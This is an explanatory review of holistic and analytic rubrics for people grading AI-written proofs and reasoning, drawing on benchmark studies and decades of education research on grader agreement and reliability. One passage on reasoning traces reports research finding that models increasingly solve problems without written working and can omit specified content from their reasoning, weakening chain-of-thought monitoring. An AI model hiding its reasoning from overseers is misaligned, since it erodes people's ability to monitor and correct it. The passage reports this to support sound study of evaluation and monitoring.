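# Analytic and holistic rubrics for human grading of model reasoning

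## What graders judge and what kinds of rubric they use

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write mathematical proofs, worked solutions and long passages of reasoning, and developers and researchers often ask people to grade this writing. A grader (also called a rater, annotator, marker or labeler) scores each piece of model output, called a response. Graders usually work from a rubric, a set of written criteria with descriptions of what earns each score. Graders using a holistic rubric weigh all the criteria together and give one overall score, while those using an analytic rubric score each criterion separately. Education researchers have compared the two on student work for decades, but research on people grading model output is much newer.

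### One flawed solution, graded three ways

Suppose a model has to decide, with proof, whether 8191 is a prime number, and produces this solution:

> 8191 equals 2¹³ − 1. The exponent 13 is prime. Whenever p is prime, 2ᵖ − 1 is prime as well. Therefore 8191 is prime.

The answer is right, since 8191 is prime. The third sentence is false because 11 is prime, yet 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89. The conclusion depends entirely on that sentence, so the solution does not prove that 8191 is prime.

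One grader gives a single overall score from 0 to 3. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of research-level proof problems, uses such a scale, where 0 means no progress, 1 minor progress, 2 major progress and 3 full progress. The grader might give this solution a 1, because the form 2¹³ − 1 is a real start, as a known theorem about such numbers leaves only 53 and 79 as prime factors to test. Anyone who later reads the 1 can tell that the solution fell well short, but not whether it failed through a false rule, a slip in arithmetic or an argument that stopped halfway.

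A second grader scores four criteria from 0 to 3, giving 3 for the final answer, 0 for soundness of the steps, 1 for completeness and 3 for clarity. The separate scores show where the solution fails, but adding them gives 7 out of 12, a middling total for a proof that establishes nothing. An AI grader made this mistake in one case in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). The proof set up its central object wrongly, so the sound theorem it then applied to that object was meaningless there. The AI grader added up credit criterion by criterion and ignored the early error's effect on the later steps. The human experts in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, were stricter. They marked down circular reasoning and unstated assumptions as well as wrong calculations. When a proof left out a necessary assumption, the human expert gave it 0.5 out of 1, while one AI grader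 gave 0.9 to a proof with the same gap.

Another grader compares the solution with a second one. The second solution notes that 91² is larger than 8191, so a composite 8191 would have a prime factor below 91. It begins to test those primes, claims that 19 × 431 = 8191 when the product is 8189, and concludes that 8191 is not prime. The grader must choose between a right answer with a worthless argument and a wrong answer with a good method, and many mathematicians would probably prefer the second. The grader records "second better", which doesn't show how much better the second solution was, or that neither deserves to pass.

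### Kinds of rubric

Holistic and analytic grading overlap in practice. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019), a study of marking in a British university department, places them on a continuum. At one end, the marker gives an impression without reference to any standard, and at the other, the marker counts narrow features such as errors. Between these extremes, the main difference is how markers combine the criteria into a mark. Analytic markers use an explicit rule, such as a set of weights, whereas holistic markers do it in their heads. Two holistic graders can therefore both give the 8191 solution a 1, one because the answer is right and the other because the first line is useful, and their scores will look like a shared judgment.

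Rubrics also differ in whether they fit many tasks or only one. A general rubric might contain the line "every step follows from earlier steps or from known results", which suits any proof. A task-specific rubric for the example would contain "shows that no prime below 91 divides 8191". Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, treat this distinction as separate from the one between holistic and analytic rubrics, and a rubric of either type can be general or task-specific. Designers can easily change both at once. In InfoBench, a data set that Huynh and colleagues reuse, three experts gave each model output one score from 1 to 5 under a general rubric, and also answered yes-or-no questions written for that particular instruction. If the two sets of scores differ, the cause may be the splitting into criteria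 or the more specific wording, and one cannot tell which from the data alone.

Analytic rubrics come in several forms. The table applies each to the 8191 solution, with the overall score for comparison.

| Form | What the grader scores | Result for the 8191 solution |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (holistic) | The whole response, 0 to 3 | 1 |
| Trait ratings | Answer, soundness, completeness and clarity, 0 to 3 each | 3, 0, 1, 3 |
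| Checklist | Yes-or-no questions | Right answer: yes. False statement: yes. Calculation error: no |
| Marks for parts | Points for each part of an expected proof | Limits the factors to test: 0 of 1. Tests them: 0 of 2 |
| Step labels | Each step, right or wrong | Right, right, wrong, and a fourth that graders may dispute |

Trait ratings suit qualities that come in degrees. A checklist replaces the degrees with yes or no, and some education writers would not call it a rubric because it doesn't describe levels. IMProofBench combines holistic and analytic grading. Its graders give an overall score and fill in an eight-item checklist that covers errors, such as wrong logic or invented results, and achievements, such as a key insight.

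School examinations and mathematical olympiads commonly give marks for parts of a solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, includes a marking scheme of this type, with a scale from 0 to 7, checkpoints that earn credit and items that earn none. Such schemes can penalize a correct solution that uses a method the scheme's author did not foresee. Someone who proves that 8191 is prime by testing only 53 and 79 has done everything necessary, but would lose marks under a scheme that requires a test of every prime below 91. To address this, MathArena's instructions for an AI grader include matching the steps of a different valid method to equivalent checkpoints.

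Step labels locate an error most exactly, but the rubric has to settle in advance how to label a step that follows correctly from a false one. The last line of the 8191 solution is such a step. One grader will label it right because the inference is valid, and another will label it wrong because the line before it is false. Designers can also collect labels and an overall judgment together, as Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *RealMath-Eval* for 224 high-school examination answers. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, judges gave only a verdict of correct or incorrect on the whole proof. They had to justify it in writing, could comment on single sentences, and could abstain when a proof was beyond their expertise. The written reasons recover part of what a bare verdict leaves out, but someone has to read them because they can't be averaged.

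### Final proofs and reasoning traces

"Model reasoning" can mean either the proof or explanation that a model submits as its answer, or the trace, often called a chain of thought, that it generates before the answer. In IMProofBench, models submit their answers through a separate tool, and graders see only those submissions.

A grader of a final proof judges whether the argument holds, regardless of how the model came to write it. From a trace, a grader may also conclude that the model reached its answer in the way the text describes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and sound if its steps are correct and fit together. A trace may have either property without the other. For example, if a trace uses a false rule to conclude that 8191 is prime, the model could have recalled the answer from published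 lists of primes of the form 2ⁿ − 1 and added the rule without relying on it. A grader can see that the rule is false, but cannot tell from the trace whether the model used it.

Experiments suggest that this gap is wide. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues cut traces off after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model appeared to check its own work read almost alike. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. AI judges reading the text could only partly identify such decisive steps, and did worst on traces that ended in a correct answer. The study did not test human readers, who might do better, though the wording of the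 two steps would barely help them tell the steps apart. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a study of nine openly available models, the most common mismatch was a trace that continued after the model had settled on its answer.

The problem is growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of them weakened faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition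 student an estimated 40 minutes. For the models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, traced the growing ability to reason without written steps partly to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so further progress will probably strengthen it.

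Traces can still be useful to grade. Nwadike and colleagues regard imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and they propose testing it by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. A grader who only reads the trace cannot do this, because it requires an experiment on the model. A rubric for traces should therefore contain questions that a grader can answer from the text, such as "is this step correct?", and leave out questions such as "did the model understand why?"

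### What people do with the grades

The right kind of rubric depends on how the scores will be used. People who want to rank models only need to know which responses are better, so comparisons or overall scores may be enough.

An absolute success rate also needs a fixed standard. Schmitt and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, the best model they tested, solved 49% of their problems completely, but this figure depends on what their graders accept as a full solution. Comparing models with each other could not produce it, because the better of two responses may still be wrong.

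To diagnose errors, graders have to record what went wrong. Using the checklist in IMProofBench, Schmitt and colleagues reported that 10% of model solutions contained arguments showing a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept, which the overall scores could not have shown. Separate scores are most useful for this purpose, if the criteria match the errors that someone intends to fix.

Developers also use grades as training data. Nwadike and colleagues point to PRM800K, a large set of correctness labels for individual steps in solutions to math problems, which researchers can use both to measure models and to train them. Developers also train models on graders' choices between two responses, called preference data. Flaws in a rubric do more harm in training than in a report, because training pushes a model toward whatever earned high scores. If a proof's clarity can make up for a false rule,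 the model may learn to write clear proofs that contain false rules.

### Agreement, severity, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often graders give the same response the same score, or how close their scores are. When a second evaluator regraded 50 of the examination answers that Mao and colleagues had collected, the two scores were identical in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more. Such percentages are the simplest of several statistics for agreement.

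Severity is a grader's tendency to score lower than other graders would, and leniency is the opposite. If one grader always gives a point less than a colleague, the two never agree exactly, but they put the responses in the same order. The ranking of models is still reliable if both graders grade every model, but not if the severe grader receives most of one model's responses. Success rates become less accurate in either case.

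Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in what the graders are measuring, as opposed to error:

reliability = real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses. If those differences account for 80% of the variance, and chance and the graders' inconsistencies account for the other 20%, the reliability is 0.8. High agreement does not guarantee high reliability. Graders who give every response a 3 agree perfectly, but because their scores do not vary, they cannot be used to tell good responses from bad ones.

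Validity is how far the scores support the conclusions that people draw from them. Suppose three graders read the 8191 solution and all believe its rule that 2ᵖ − 1 is prime whenever p is prime. The belief is easy to hold because the rule is true for the first four primes, which give 3, 7, 31 and 127. Each grader awards a 3, so they agree completely on a wrong score. A reliability estimate based on their scores would not expose the mistake, because it cannot distinguish an error that every grader repeats from a real quality of the response. This risk is unusually high with model-written proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion can make a whole argument unsound while the rest remains locally correct, and that the error may be invisible on the surface. Another grader with the same training and belief would also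 award a 3, but one who tried p = 11 would get 2047, which is 23 × 89, and see that the rule is false.

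## What education research found when it compared the two kinds of rubric

Education researchers have compared holistic and analytic rubrics on essays, science tasks, speaking tests and medical examinations, and neither has been consistently better. Short summaries of the evidence also conflict, even in two papers that cite the same 2002 work by Weigle. *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (2024), a paper on assessing second-language learners, reports that graders generally agree more when grading holistically, while *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment* (Han and Huang, 2017) states that analytic grading can be more reliable.

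Some of the conflict arises because researchers compared different scores. Analytic grading usually produces a score for each criterion and a sum of those scores. Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, distinguish both from the overall score that a grader gives directly to a whole text. A single criterion can have low reliability while the sum has high reliability, so the same data can make analytic grading look worse or better than holistic grading, depending on which score is used.

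### Results that favor analytic scores

*Integrated writing scores based on holistic and multi-trait scales* (Ohta, Plakans and Gebril, 2018) compared a holistic rubric with a multi-trait rubric, which rates each trait separately. Five graders used both rubrics to score 60 essays by university students of English, and the multi-trait scores were more reliable. Because the same people graded the same essays both ways, differences between graders or essays cannot explain the result.

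The task may explain this result. The students had to write about texts they had read, so graders had to judge the use of sources as well as the writing, and they scored source use more reliably than any other trait. Giving source use its own line in the rubric probably made every grader consider it, when some would otherwise have skipped it. Proofs also have features that some graders might skip, such as whether the argument covers every case.

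*A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* found a larger difference in 325 research manuscripts by medical students. Markers' scores for the same manuscript differed by an average of 6.63 points under a holistic rubric and 3.46 under an analytic one. The share of manuscripts that needed an adjudicator fell from 18.7% to 6.8%. However, the school used the holistic rubric from 2016 to 2018 and the analytic one from 2019 to 2021, and the average gap between markers was already shrinking before the change. It fell from 8.04 to 6.21 to 5.60 points in the holistic years, then to 5.04, 3.45 and 3.26 in the analytic years. Much of this decline could have come from markers gaining practice.

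According to *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), Jönsson and Svingby analyzed 75 studies and found that rubrics can improve reliability if they are analytic and topic-specific, and if graders also get examples or training. As in the InfoBench data, the effect of separate scores is confounded with that of more specific wording, and in this review also with that of training. Jönsson and Balan report in *Analytic or Holistic* (2018) that most of the assessments in the review still fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability.

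More detailed wording can raise reliability by itself. Han and Huang describe an experiment by Knoch in which ten experienced graders scored 100 papers with two scales and were significantly more reliable with the one that described each level in more detail. Analytic rubrics tend to have more detailed descriptions than holistic ones, so part of their apparent advantage may come from that detail and not from the separate scores.

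### Results that favor holistic scores

*Evaluation of Score Quality From an Assessment of Student Competencies*, by Roduta Roberts, Werther and Alves, analyzed a practical examination of 99 occupational therapy students at the University of Alberta. Seven pairs of graders each assessed 11 to 17 students, scoring six competencies on a four-point scale and giving an overall score. Reliability was 0.87 for the overall score, 0.77 for the competency scores and 0.76 for their total.

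Roduta Roberts, Cook and Chao (2020), in *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability*, repeated the comparison with 95 students, and the overall score was again more reliable. This study describes its procedure in more detail, and two of those details may help explain the result. Graders gave the overall score after scoring all six competencies on an analytic rubric, so graders who give only an overall score might be less reliable. Most of the graders also taught in the students' first year and knew them. Two teachers who share an opinion of a student will tend to agree on an overall score, however the student performs in the examination. People who grade model output could agree for the same reason if they know which model wrote each response.

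Han and Huang describe an experiment in which Barkaoui had 31 novice and 29 experienced graders score 24 essays. Graders agreed with each other more closely when they scored holistically. When they scored analytically, they were more consistent with themselves, especially the novices, and distinguished more finely between students' abilities. In a later study, Barkaoui again found lower agreement with the analytic rubric. *A comparison of holistic, analytic, and part marking models in speaking assessment* reports that Barkaoui attributed this to the rubric capturing more of the graders' "diversity of opinions and values".

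The same paper summarizes an experiment by Harsch and Martin that supports that explanation. Graders applied one rating scale to the whole text, to each of four criteria, and to the separate descriptions within each criterion. They agreed less as the scoring became more detailed. Since the scale did not change, Harsch and Martin concluded that the broader scores had hidden differences in how graders applied the descriptions. Holistic scoring hid the same kind of difference between the two graders who gave the 8191 solution a 1 for different reasons, and separate scores would have exposed it.

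### Studies that found little difference

Klein and colleagues (1998), in *Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks*, compared the two methods on hands-on science tasks for students in grades 5, 8 and 10. Analytic scoring took much longer, but readers agreed more closely when they used it. Once the researchers averaged the scores over all the questions in a task, a student's holistic score was just as reliable as the analytic one, so the extra reading time had very little benefit for someone who needs only a total for each student.

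An analytic format may be worth the extra effort when the scores have to guide improvement. Waltman, Kahn and Koency (1998), in *Alternative approaches to scoring*, tried two scoring methods on six middle-school science tasks. Both were broadly holistic, but one presented the criteria in a more analytic format, and the graders overwhelmingly preferred that one for learning how to improve teaching.

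The study by Schipolowski and Böhme is the most informative of this group because it reports all the kinds of score. They collected texts from 1,365 German eighth-graders, who each completed two of seven writing tasks. Seven graders used a checklist of 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the grammar was adequate or the text had a clear structure. A second group of seven, two of whom were also in the first, gave each text an overall score on a five-level scale, as well as broad scores for content, style and language correctness. Graders trained for about 80 hours on each system, far longer than most projects could manage.

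The typical checklist criterion had a reliability of 0.46, so more than half of the variation in its scores was error. The vocabulary criterion did so badly on every task that the researchers dropped it from their later analyses. But the sum of the 14 criteria had a reliability of 0.73, slightly above the overall score's 0.69. Holistic grading therefore looks much better than analytic grading when the overall score is compared with single criteria, but about equal when it is compared with their sum.

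Two graders typically gave the same answer on a checklist criterion 83% of the time and the same overall score only 57% of the time. These raw percentages would suggest yet another conclusion, but they don't account for chance agreement, which is common when there are only two possible answers. On the five-level scale, 97% of the paired scores were identical or one level apart.

Han and Huang found even less difference in reliability between the sum and the overall score. Ten graders at a Turkish university scored 36 argumentative essays holistically, then scored the same essays analytically three weeks later, using a weighted sum of five criteria. The reliability of a single grader's scores was 0.43 for holistic grading and 0.41 for analytic grading. Averaging the scores of all ten graders raised it to 0.88 and 0.87.

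These figures are nearly equal because two changes cancelled out. With the analytic rubric, graders differed less in severity, which fell from 17.6% of the variance in holistic scores to 9.6% in analytic ones. But they were less consistent about particular essays: disagreement of this kind, together with unexplained error, rose from 39.8% to 49.8%. The change in severity matters for success rates. In a ranking where every grader scores every response, severity drops out, and the reliability of a single grader is about 0.52 for holistic scores and 0.45 for analytic ones. All the graders used the holistic rubric first, however, so the study cannot separate the effect of the rubric from that of practice.

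### Grading each assignment instead of each criterion

Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to two groups. Both groups graded four 12-year-old students of English, each of whom had written four texts. The "analytic" group received one assignment at a time during a semester, graded each text, and used those grades to decide on a final grade. The "holistic" group received all the texts together and gave only a final grade. Neither group scored separate criteria such as grammar or organization, so the study did not test analytic rubrics, although people often cite it as evidence for them.

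Teachers in the analytic group gave identical final grades in 66% of comparisons, against 46% in the holistic group. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.60 against 0.41. When the researchers also counted grades one step apart as agreement, the gap fell to 4 percentage points, at 94% and 90%. Both groups ranked the students in almost the same order and gave similar reasons for their grades, so the teachers differed mainly over which grade a text deserved.

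With only four students, one unusual case could have shifted these figures considerably. The paper also reports 91 pairs of teachers in the analytic group, although 13 teachers form only 78 pairs. The analytic group saw the texts over a semester, so familiarity with them may have helped as much as the grades for each assignment.

*Analytic or holistic* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) followed this up with 74 teachers, randomly assigned to one of the two methods in either English or mathematics. Agreement was again higher with analytic grading. The effect was statistically significant in English and weaker in mathematics, the only subject in these comparisons close to proofs. Teachers who graded analytically also gave less informative justifications for their grades. They often referred to grade levels without naming any criterion, whereas holistic graders named criteria more often. If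 the researchers kept their earlier definition of "analytic", this result also concerns grades for assignments.

That is still useful for grading models, because it suggests scoring a model's responses separately instead of forming one impression of the whole set. *A comparison of holistic, analytic, and part marking models in speaking assessment* tested this idea more directly. Graders scored a four-part English speaking test in three ways: one score for the whole test, one for each of four criteria, or one for each part. All three methods used the same level descriptions, so the rubric's wording cannot explain the differences in results.

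In the first phase, four graders scored 240 candidates. Scores for each part separated the candidates into about 6.5 distinguishable levels of ability, compared with about 3.5 for a single overall score. In the second phase, ten graders scored 400 candidates. Scores for each part distinguished about 6.6 levels, compared with about 5.6 for scores on each criterion. Both methods gave each candidate four scores, so the number of scores cannot explain the advantage of marking by part. When graders mark by part, each additional score draws on new evidence from another answer rather than a second judgement of the same one.

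The choice of method also changed individual results more than you would expect from the correlations. Overall scores and scores by part correlated at 0.88, yet about 31% of candidates moved to a different proficiency level. In the second phase, the correlation was 0.80 and about 48% moved, nearly always to an adjacent level. One grader said they were less likely to notice a weak performance on one part when marking the whole test.

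### Checklists and global ratings in medicine

Medical schools test practical skills in examinations where candidates perform a different task at each of several stations, such as a simulated operation. Examiners have long argued over whether to score these tasks with checklists or with global ratings, which ask for broader judgments of quality. The debate resembles the one over analytic and holistic rubrics, but many global rating scales contain several items, which makes them closer to the trait ratings used for essays than to a single overall score.

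A systematic review pooled 45 studies that used both checklists and global ratings to assess doctors and trainees in simulated tasks. Agreement between graders was similar, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings had higher estimated reliability across stations, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists. This measures how consistently candidates keep their relative standing from one task to another. Each of these two estimates comes from ten studies, and their margins of error overlap, so the true difference could be small.

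The higher reliability of global ratings has two possible explanations. Broad judgments may capture a general skill that candidates carry from task to task, while a checklist records whether they completed the steps of one procedure. Alternatively, a candidate's confident manner may impress the examiner at every station. The reliability figures cannot distinguish these explanations, but other information about the candidates can.

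Regehr and colleagues (1998) examined 53 surgery residents at eight stations, with two qualified surgeons grading at each. One surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the global rating that followed it and 0.85 for the global rating alone. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in residents' years of training. Adding the global rating raised this to 71%, so the surgeons' broad judgments contained information about skill that the checklist had missed. The researchers found a similar pattern when they predicted independent evaluations of the finished operations.

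Filling in the checklist first did not significantly improve the global ratings, which is evidence against requiring experts to complete one just to prepare for an overall score. This finding depends on the graders being experts, because a surgeon knows which omissions matter without a list and a less qualified examiner may not. The advantage is also not universal. In the pooled studies, checklists and global ratings usually had similar evidence of validity, and *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, a study of simulated pediatric emergencies, found agreement above 0.9 with both.

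The two methods disagreed more sharply over individual candidates in a final examination in Rwanda. Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and Reliability of Global Rating versus Checklist Scores*, compared them for 36 students at 15 stations. The students' overall results correlated at 0.92. Nobody failed a station on the checklists, but the global ratings included six failures at four stations, although the same examiner gave both scores each time. A checklist lets a candidate make up for a serious fault with points for routine steps, which is the same problem as with the summed scores for the 8191 solution. Ibrahim and colleagues take the failures as a sign that global ratings discriminate better. That may be right, but they had no independent measure of who deserved to fail, and at two stations the global rating passed every student.

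### Why the results differ

The table lists the studies that reported more than one kind of score. The researchers used different statistics, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Study | What the figures describe | One criterion | Sum of criteria | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schipolowski and Böhme | Reliability between graders | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Han and Huang | Reliability of ten graders' average | Not given | 0.87 | 0.88 |
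| Roduta Roberts and colleagues, first study | Reliability of paired graders' scores | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Regehr and colleagues | Reliability across stations | Not given | 0.79 | 0.85 (global rating alone) |

A sum can be more reliable than its parts because errors partly cancel. Suppose that four criteria measure the same underlying quality, and that each has a reliability of 0.5. The real variance and the error variance of each criterion are then equal, and both can be set to 1. Averaging the four scores leaves the real variance at 1, because the underlying quality is the same in all of them. If the errors are independent, a score that is too high on one criterion will often meet one that is too low on another, and the error variance falls to a quarter:

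reliability of the average = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

Errors on separate criteria are rarely independent when one person gives all the scores. A grader who likes a response tends to be generous on every criterion, and one who dislikes it tends to be harsh on all of them. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls the separate scores together. If the errors correlate at *c*, the error variance of an average of *k* criteria is:

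error variance = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*) ÷ *k*

With four criteria and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the error variance of the average score is 2.8 ÷ 4 = 0.7. The reliability is then 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.59, only slightly above the 0.5 of a single criterion. Adding more criteria cannot bring the error variance below 0.6, so the reliability cannot exceed about 0.63. Adding a second grader whose errors are independent of the first's helps more, because the average of two overall scores, each with a reliability of 0.5, has a reliability of about 0.67.

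The German data allow a rough check. If the 14 criteria had all measured the same quality with independent errors, a typical reliability of 0.46 per criterion would have given the sum a reliability of about 0.92. Schipolowski and Böhme found 0.73. Some of the shortfall arises because spelling and argument are different qualities. But the five content criteria should have more in common, and their sum still reached only 0.60, compared with the roughly 0.81 that independent errors would have given.

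The design of the checklist probably contributed to this. If a grader decided that a student had misunderstood the task, the other content criteria automatically became "not reached", so one wrong decision produced five wrong scores. A rubric for proofs can have the same fault even if no score automatically determines another. A grader who accepts the false rule in the 8191 solution will score it too high for both soundness and completeness, and averaging the two scores cannot remove the shared error.

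The Alberta results look like an extreme case, because adding up six competency scores did not raise reliability at all. However, the reliability figure for the competency scores may already pool the six. In the second study, the halo effect seemed to vary greatly between graders. One grader's scores for different competencies correlated at between 0.73 and 0.94, and another's at between −0.14 and 0.48. Each grader saw only 8 to 14 students, so chance explains part of this difference. Still, the difference suggests that a project with few graders could get nearly independent or nearly identical scores across criteria, depending on whom it hires.

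Graders can also work backward from the total. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, part of their research on mathematics examinations, Moons and Vandervieren report that a major source of variation between graders is conflict between the marking scheme's grade and the grader's own view of the answer. A grader who sees such a conflict can adjust a few criteria until the total looks right, and the separate scores then add little to an overall score. Moons and Vandervieren developed a method in which graders select preset feedback items, and studied whether hiding the resulting grade makes graders more consistent.

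Holistic grading avoids the false appearance of separate evidence, but graders may weight the criteria differently. When Han and Huang interviewed four of their graders, three said content had influenced their holistic scores most, and the fourth said grammar. *Raters' perceptions of rating scales criteria* found that graders who scored holistically paid attention to all aspects of an essay but justified their scores mainly by organization and content. In Han and Huang's study, graders differed less in severity when they used the analytic rubric, perhaps because its weights were fixed, even though they disagreed more about individual essays.

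Scores on different criteria can correlate highly without a halo effect, since good qualities often occur together. Schipolowski and Böhme had their second group score content and style in separate rounds, with the texts in a new random order each time, so that one score would have less influence on the next. After correction for disagreement between graders, content and style still correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 on the four tasks for which they give figures. Content and language correctness correlated at only about 0.64. Students with good content really did tend to write in a good style, so scoring style separately from content would add little information.

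If two people grade each response, a designer can estimate how much of the correlation between soundness and clarity scores comes from the graders. The designer compares the correlation when the same grader gives both scores with the correlation between one grader's soundness scores and the other's clarity scores. A real connection between the two qualities raises both correlations, while an impression that only one grader has raises only the first. If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.4, much of the apparent connection comes from the graders. The check would miss an impression that both graders share, such as trust in confident writing, because it would raise both correlations.

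## What happens when people grade model reasoning

The education studies all dealt with work by people. Researchers who collect human grades of model-written reasoning rarely set out to compare rubrics. IMProofBench comes close to such a comparison because its graders gave the same proofs both an overall score and eight yes-or-no marks. Schmitt and colleagues checked these grades by having more than one mathematician grade the answers to 43 questions, which produced 144 pairs of judgments.

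### Overall scores and separate marks on the same proofs

The overall scores, from 0 to 3, matched exactly in 81 of 144 pairs (56.2%) and were within one point in 129 (89.6%). The other 15 pairs differed by two or three points. Agreement on the separate marks varied widely.

| Mark | What the grader decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | Is the final answer right? | 93.7% |
| Problem understanding | Does the response identify what it has to prove or calculate? | 81.5% |
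| Useful progress | Would it help someone who is learning the topic? | 75.9% |
| Hallucinated facts | Does it cite theorems, papers or results that do not exist? | 74.4% |
| Conceptual error | Does it fundamentally misunderstand a concept? | 74.0% |
| Calculation error | Does it contain a mistake in arithmetic or algebra? | 70.4% |
| Mathematical insight | Does it show a creative or new approach? | 68.9% |
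| Incorrect logic | Does it contain a flawed step? | 66.7% |

All of these figures are higher than the 56.2% agreement on the overall score, but that does not make the marks more reliable. Two graders who chose at random, with every option equally likely, would agree half the time on a yes-or-no mark and a quarter of the time on a four-level scale. Agreement on the overall score is therefore 31 percentage points above chance, while agreement on the mark for incorrect logic is only 17 points above.

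A fairer comparison would reduce the overall score to two levels, complete or not complete. Every pair that matched on four levels would still match, and so would a pair in which one grader gave 0 and the other gave 1. Agreement on whether a proof was complete must therefore have been at least 56.2%, and was probably much higher.

The 89.6% figure has the opposite problem, because random graders would land within one point of each other 62.5% of the time on this scale. A 2 and a 3 also count as agreement, although only a 3 means a complete solution. GPT-5.4's 49% success rate depends on that distinction, so the 89.6% does little to support it.

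When an error is rare, two graders can agree by chance much more than half the time. If each ticks "hallucinated" for a random 15% of proofs, they will both tick it for about 2% and both leave it blank for about 72%, so they will agree on 74.5% of proofs by chance. The actual agreement on this mark was 74.4%. Across the models that Schmitt and colleagues tested, every type of error except incorrect logic occurred in well under 20% of responses. The rate was probably higher in the proofs that two people graded, and at a rate of 25%, chance agreement would be only 62.5%. Agreement of 74% could therefore be fairly good or no better than chance, depending on how often the graders used the mark.

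Incorrect logic was more common, appearing in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. At that rate, two graders would agree 52% of the time by chance, so the mark with the lowest percentage agreement is not necessarily the least reliable of the eight.

Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements by hand and found that the second grader was sometimes wrong. A model had cited a result that exists and applies, but the second grader did not know it and marked the solution incorrect. The first grader had usually written the question and knew the field better. The published scores come from these question authors, so they should contain fewer mistakes of this kind than the comparison suggests.

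According to Schmitt and colleagues, models typically make only one wrong claim or unjustified assumption in a proof, and present it confidently, for example by saying that a "well-known result" implies the key step. A grader outside the specialty cannot tell from that phrase whether the theorem is real but obscure or invented. The rubric cannot help the grader with this, but having time to look up the citation can help.

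### Verdicts, finer scales and types of error

A simpler rubric leaves graders fewer ways to disagree. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges labeled 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. About 10% of the proofs each went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. About 43% of all the proofs were labeled correct, so two judges would agree by chance only about 51% of the time.

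From the 90.4%, the researchers estimated how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* ≈ 0.05

This calculation treats failing a sound proof and passing a flawed one as equally likely. However, the coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which always makes a flawed proof look correct. If judges made only this mistake, they would label *q*(1 − *m*) = 0.57 of the proofs incorrect and disagree about 2*qm*(1 − *m*) = 0.096 of them, where *q* is the share of proofs that are flawed and *m* is the share of flawed proofs that a judge passes. Dividing the second equation by the first gives *m* ≈ 0.08, so *q* ≈ 0.62.

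On these assumptions, judges pass about 8% of flawed proofs. Those proofs make up about 5% of the whole corpus and about one in eight of the proofs labeled correct. The second figure matters more to someone who trains a model on the proofs labeled correct. It would be higher if some errors were so well hidden that both judges tended to miss them, because their matching verdicts would count as agreement.

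Clearer instructions could not have prevented most of these disagreements, because the judges already knew that the error would count. The researchers instead showed judges an AI-written list of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict. Judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Their agreement with the same AI model's verdicts did not change significantly, which the researchers took as evidence that the lists had not biased them. The result also suggests that the lists changed few verdicts.

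In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used a much finer scale, the 0 to 7 scale of math olympiads. They had five experts score 435 model-written proofs to develop an automated grader called ProofGrader. An AI model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. The scheme for one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad has four checkpoints worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, and caps the total at 5 if a particular lemma is flawed.

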